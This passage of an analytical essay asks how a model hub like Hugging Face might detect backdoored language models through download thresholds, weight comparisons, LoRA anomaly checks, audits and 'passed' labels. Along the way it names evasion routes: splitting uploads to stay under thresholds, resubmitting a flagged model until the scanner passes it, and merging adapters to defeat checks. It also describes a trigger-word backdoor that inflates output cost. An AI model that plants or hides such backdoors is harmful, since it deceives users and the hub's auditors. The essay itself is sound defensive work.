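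The fake OpenAI repository that HiddenLayer found shows the limits of a download rule. It had more than 200,000 downloads in less than 18 hours. At a steady rate, it would have reached 100 downloads in about half a minute and gained roughly 7,000 more during a 40-minute test. Even if someone had inflated the count tenfold, about 700 of those downloads would have been real. The hub would have to keep models that spread this fast off the trending list until the test finished.

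An attacker who knew the rule could also publish 50 copies of a model and hope each stayed below 100 downloads. The hub could respond by adding up the downloads of all repositories with the same weights. This would have helped with timdedid, who published one file under three names. The hub should also count the downloads of a model's descendants, so that a little-known fine-tune with 100 popular quantized copies gets tested.

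The rule would still miss an attack on a small target. If an attacker made a medical model for one hospital, it might never get more than 20 downloads but could do a lot of harm.

### Letting cheap checks go first

A hub doesn't need to run a model that is an exact copy of one it has already tested. It can identify the copy by matching hashes and reuse the earlier result, though any mistake in that result will carry over.

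Plain quantized copies are almost as easy to check when the hub has the original, because it can confirm that no weight changed by more than rounding allows. This takes no GPU and would cover a large share of downloads, since three repackaging accounts alone had about 24 percent of downloads of recent models in 2024–25.

Adapters are another good candidate, since the whole change is in a small file. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) describes a check that compares the size of the changes in an adapter with the size of those in ordinary adapters. The check takes less than a second on one processor core for an adapter to a 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model. The tester doesn't have to know the trigger, and runs the model only if the adapter looks unusual, to find out what the model responds to.

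*Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) takes a similar approach with three base models from Meta, Alibaba and Google. For each model, it used 400 harmless adapters to learn what normal changes look like and made 100 poisoned ones. In the poisoned adapters, more of the change lay along a few directions. The paper argues that running models on test prompts is too slow for a hub. The estimates above suggest that it is fast enough for popular models, but a one-second check of the weights is preferable if it works.

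It is uncertain whether this method would work on a real hub. The harmless and poisoned adapters in these experiments had the same base models and closely matched training, but adapters on Hugging Face vary widely in size and training data. An unusual but harmless adapter, such as one that teaches a model a rare language, might look as strange as a poisoned one. Full fine-tunes are even harder to check, as Tanveer's comparison showed.

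*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* also warns that the check stops working once someone merges the adapter into the base model. A hub is better placed than most testers to handle this. If it has the right base model, it can subtract those weights from the merged model and recover most of the change, with some loss from rounding.

### Random samples and audits on request

Random testing is a poor way to catch backdoors. If one upload in 10,000 has a backdoor, a random sample of 1,000 has a 90 percent chance of containing none. The hub would need to test about 30,000 to have a 95 percent chance of including at least one.

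A random sample would quickly show how many false alarms a scanner raises. Since nearly all uploads are presumably harmless, nearly all flags in the sample would be false. If a hub ran a scanner on 3,000 random language models and it flagged none, the false-positive rate would almost certainly be below 0.1 percent. At 40 minutes each, the scans would cost about $4,000 and be far more useful than another test on 13 clean models. This seems like the obvious first step before deciding on a larger audit.

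Audits on request could cover unpopular models that other rules miss. Before using a medical model, a hospital could ask the hub to test it, say which subjects matter most, and pay for the audit. A publisher might also want an audit, for the same reason a small company pays an accountant.

An attacker who planted a backdoor could also request a scan, change the model if the scanner flagged it, and resubmit it until it passed. The hub could limit each publisher's requests and avoid disclosing exactly what its scanner detected. That would make it harder for an honest publisher to fix a problem or dispute the result, so a person would have to handle those cases.

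### Should the hub do the testing?

The best argument for testing by the hub is that one test serves everybody. If 1,000 companies download a model and each runs a 40-minute scan, together they spend about $1,300 on a scan the hub could have run once for $1.33. More than 200,000 companies use Hugging Face, according to Huang, and most of them presumably don't have anyone who could interpret the results. The hub also stores the base models, earlier versions and download records, and it can stop a bad model from spreading.

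The argument against auditing is that the hub would spend a lot of money on a danger nobody has shown to be common. Matsuoka reviewed the public evidence up to 5 August 2026 and found no documented case of the full attack the paper analyzes, in which a hidden instruction makes many AI agents destroy data at once, although researchers had demonstrated its separate parts. The lack of documented cases is a reason to start small, but it is weak evidence that backdoors are absent, since hardly anyone has looked for them on a hub.

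At a 1 percent false-positive rate, a hub that publicly warned about every flagged model would wrongly accuse about 10,000 publishers for every million uploads. Many of them would be hobbyists who couldn't prove that their model has no trigger, because nobody can test every input. A hub should therefore review a flag before showing it to visitors, unless the model also does something plainly dangerous.

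Money is probably a smaller obstacle than it looks. EconoTimes reports that Hugging Face's sale to Nvidia would set aside up to $1 billion to retain employees. Testing all new versions for a year would cost less than 1 percent of that, based on the middle estimate. Nvidia also makes the GPUs the tests would run on. Hugging Face could charge companies for detailed reports, but the basic result should be free, because people who can't pay also download the models.

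Nvidia's ownership would create a conflict of interest, however, because Hugging Face would be testing both its owner's models and those of competitors. The power to label rival models unsafe would also add to Nvidia's control over AI distribution, which Stan reports the Justice Department is already examining.

### What a "passed" label would mean

Most models would pass, so people would see that label far more often than a warning. Under the same assumptions as before (one backdoor in 10,000, 87.8 percent detection and 1 percent false positives), about 12 of the 100 backdoored models in a million would pass. A model with the label would have about a 1 in 81,000 chance of being backdoored, roughly one-eighth the chance for an untested model.

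If the test caught only 20 percent of the backdoors that attackers use, the chance would be about 1 in 12,400. The label would look the same, but users would learn almost nothing from it. A hub can't know which case is closer to the truth, because its detection rate comes from tests on backdoors that researchers made.

The label might also lead people to take more risks with a model. For example, a company might give an AI agent access to its customer records because its model had passed. Matsuoka notes that a model on an isolated computer can't send data anywhere by itself, whatever is in its weights, while even a clean model can do serious damage if it has too many permissions. The hub tests the weights without knowing what permissions the model will have.

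Some harmful behavior would probably pass because nobody thought to test for it. In *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor that made models write summaries of legal cases six to seven times longer than the user had asked for. The summaries were still accurate, but a user would pay more for them, since AI companies often charge several times as much for a model's output as for its input. In one version, the word "briefly" triggered the backdoor, so ordinary users could set it off without knowing. Li and colleagues could detect the backdoor with a method designed for it, but a scanner that looks for insecure code or a repeated phrase would probably not flag the model.

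A more accurate label would list the test, the date, the exact version of the model and the scanner's measured error rates. "No fixed-phrase trigger found" is rightly less reassuring than "passed". The hub should remove the label as soon as the owner changes the weights.

### Who should test the hub?

Outside auditors would not have Nvidia's conflict of interest, and they have already shown they can work on a large scale. Düzgün, who is not part of Hugging Face, scanned every public model repository for tampered templates. AI Forensics tested popular image editors that the site was promoting. But outsiders may not have access to gated models, can't disable anything, and would need somebody to pay for a continuous audit. Governments or a group of companies that depend on open models could pay for it.

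It would be reasonable for the hub to compare weights and test popular models, while outsiders measure how well it does this. An independent evaluator could test a hub's audit as NIST tested TrojAI's detectors. It would privately submit a few hundred models, some clean and some with new kinds of backdoor, and publish how often the audit flagged clean models and how often it missed backdoors. Hugging Face itself has recommended publishing error rates for moderation.
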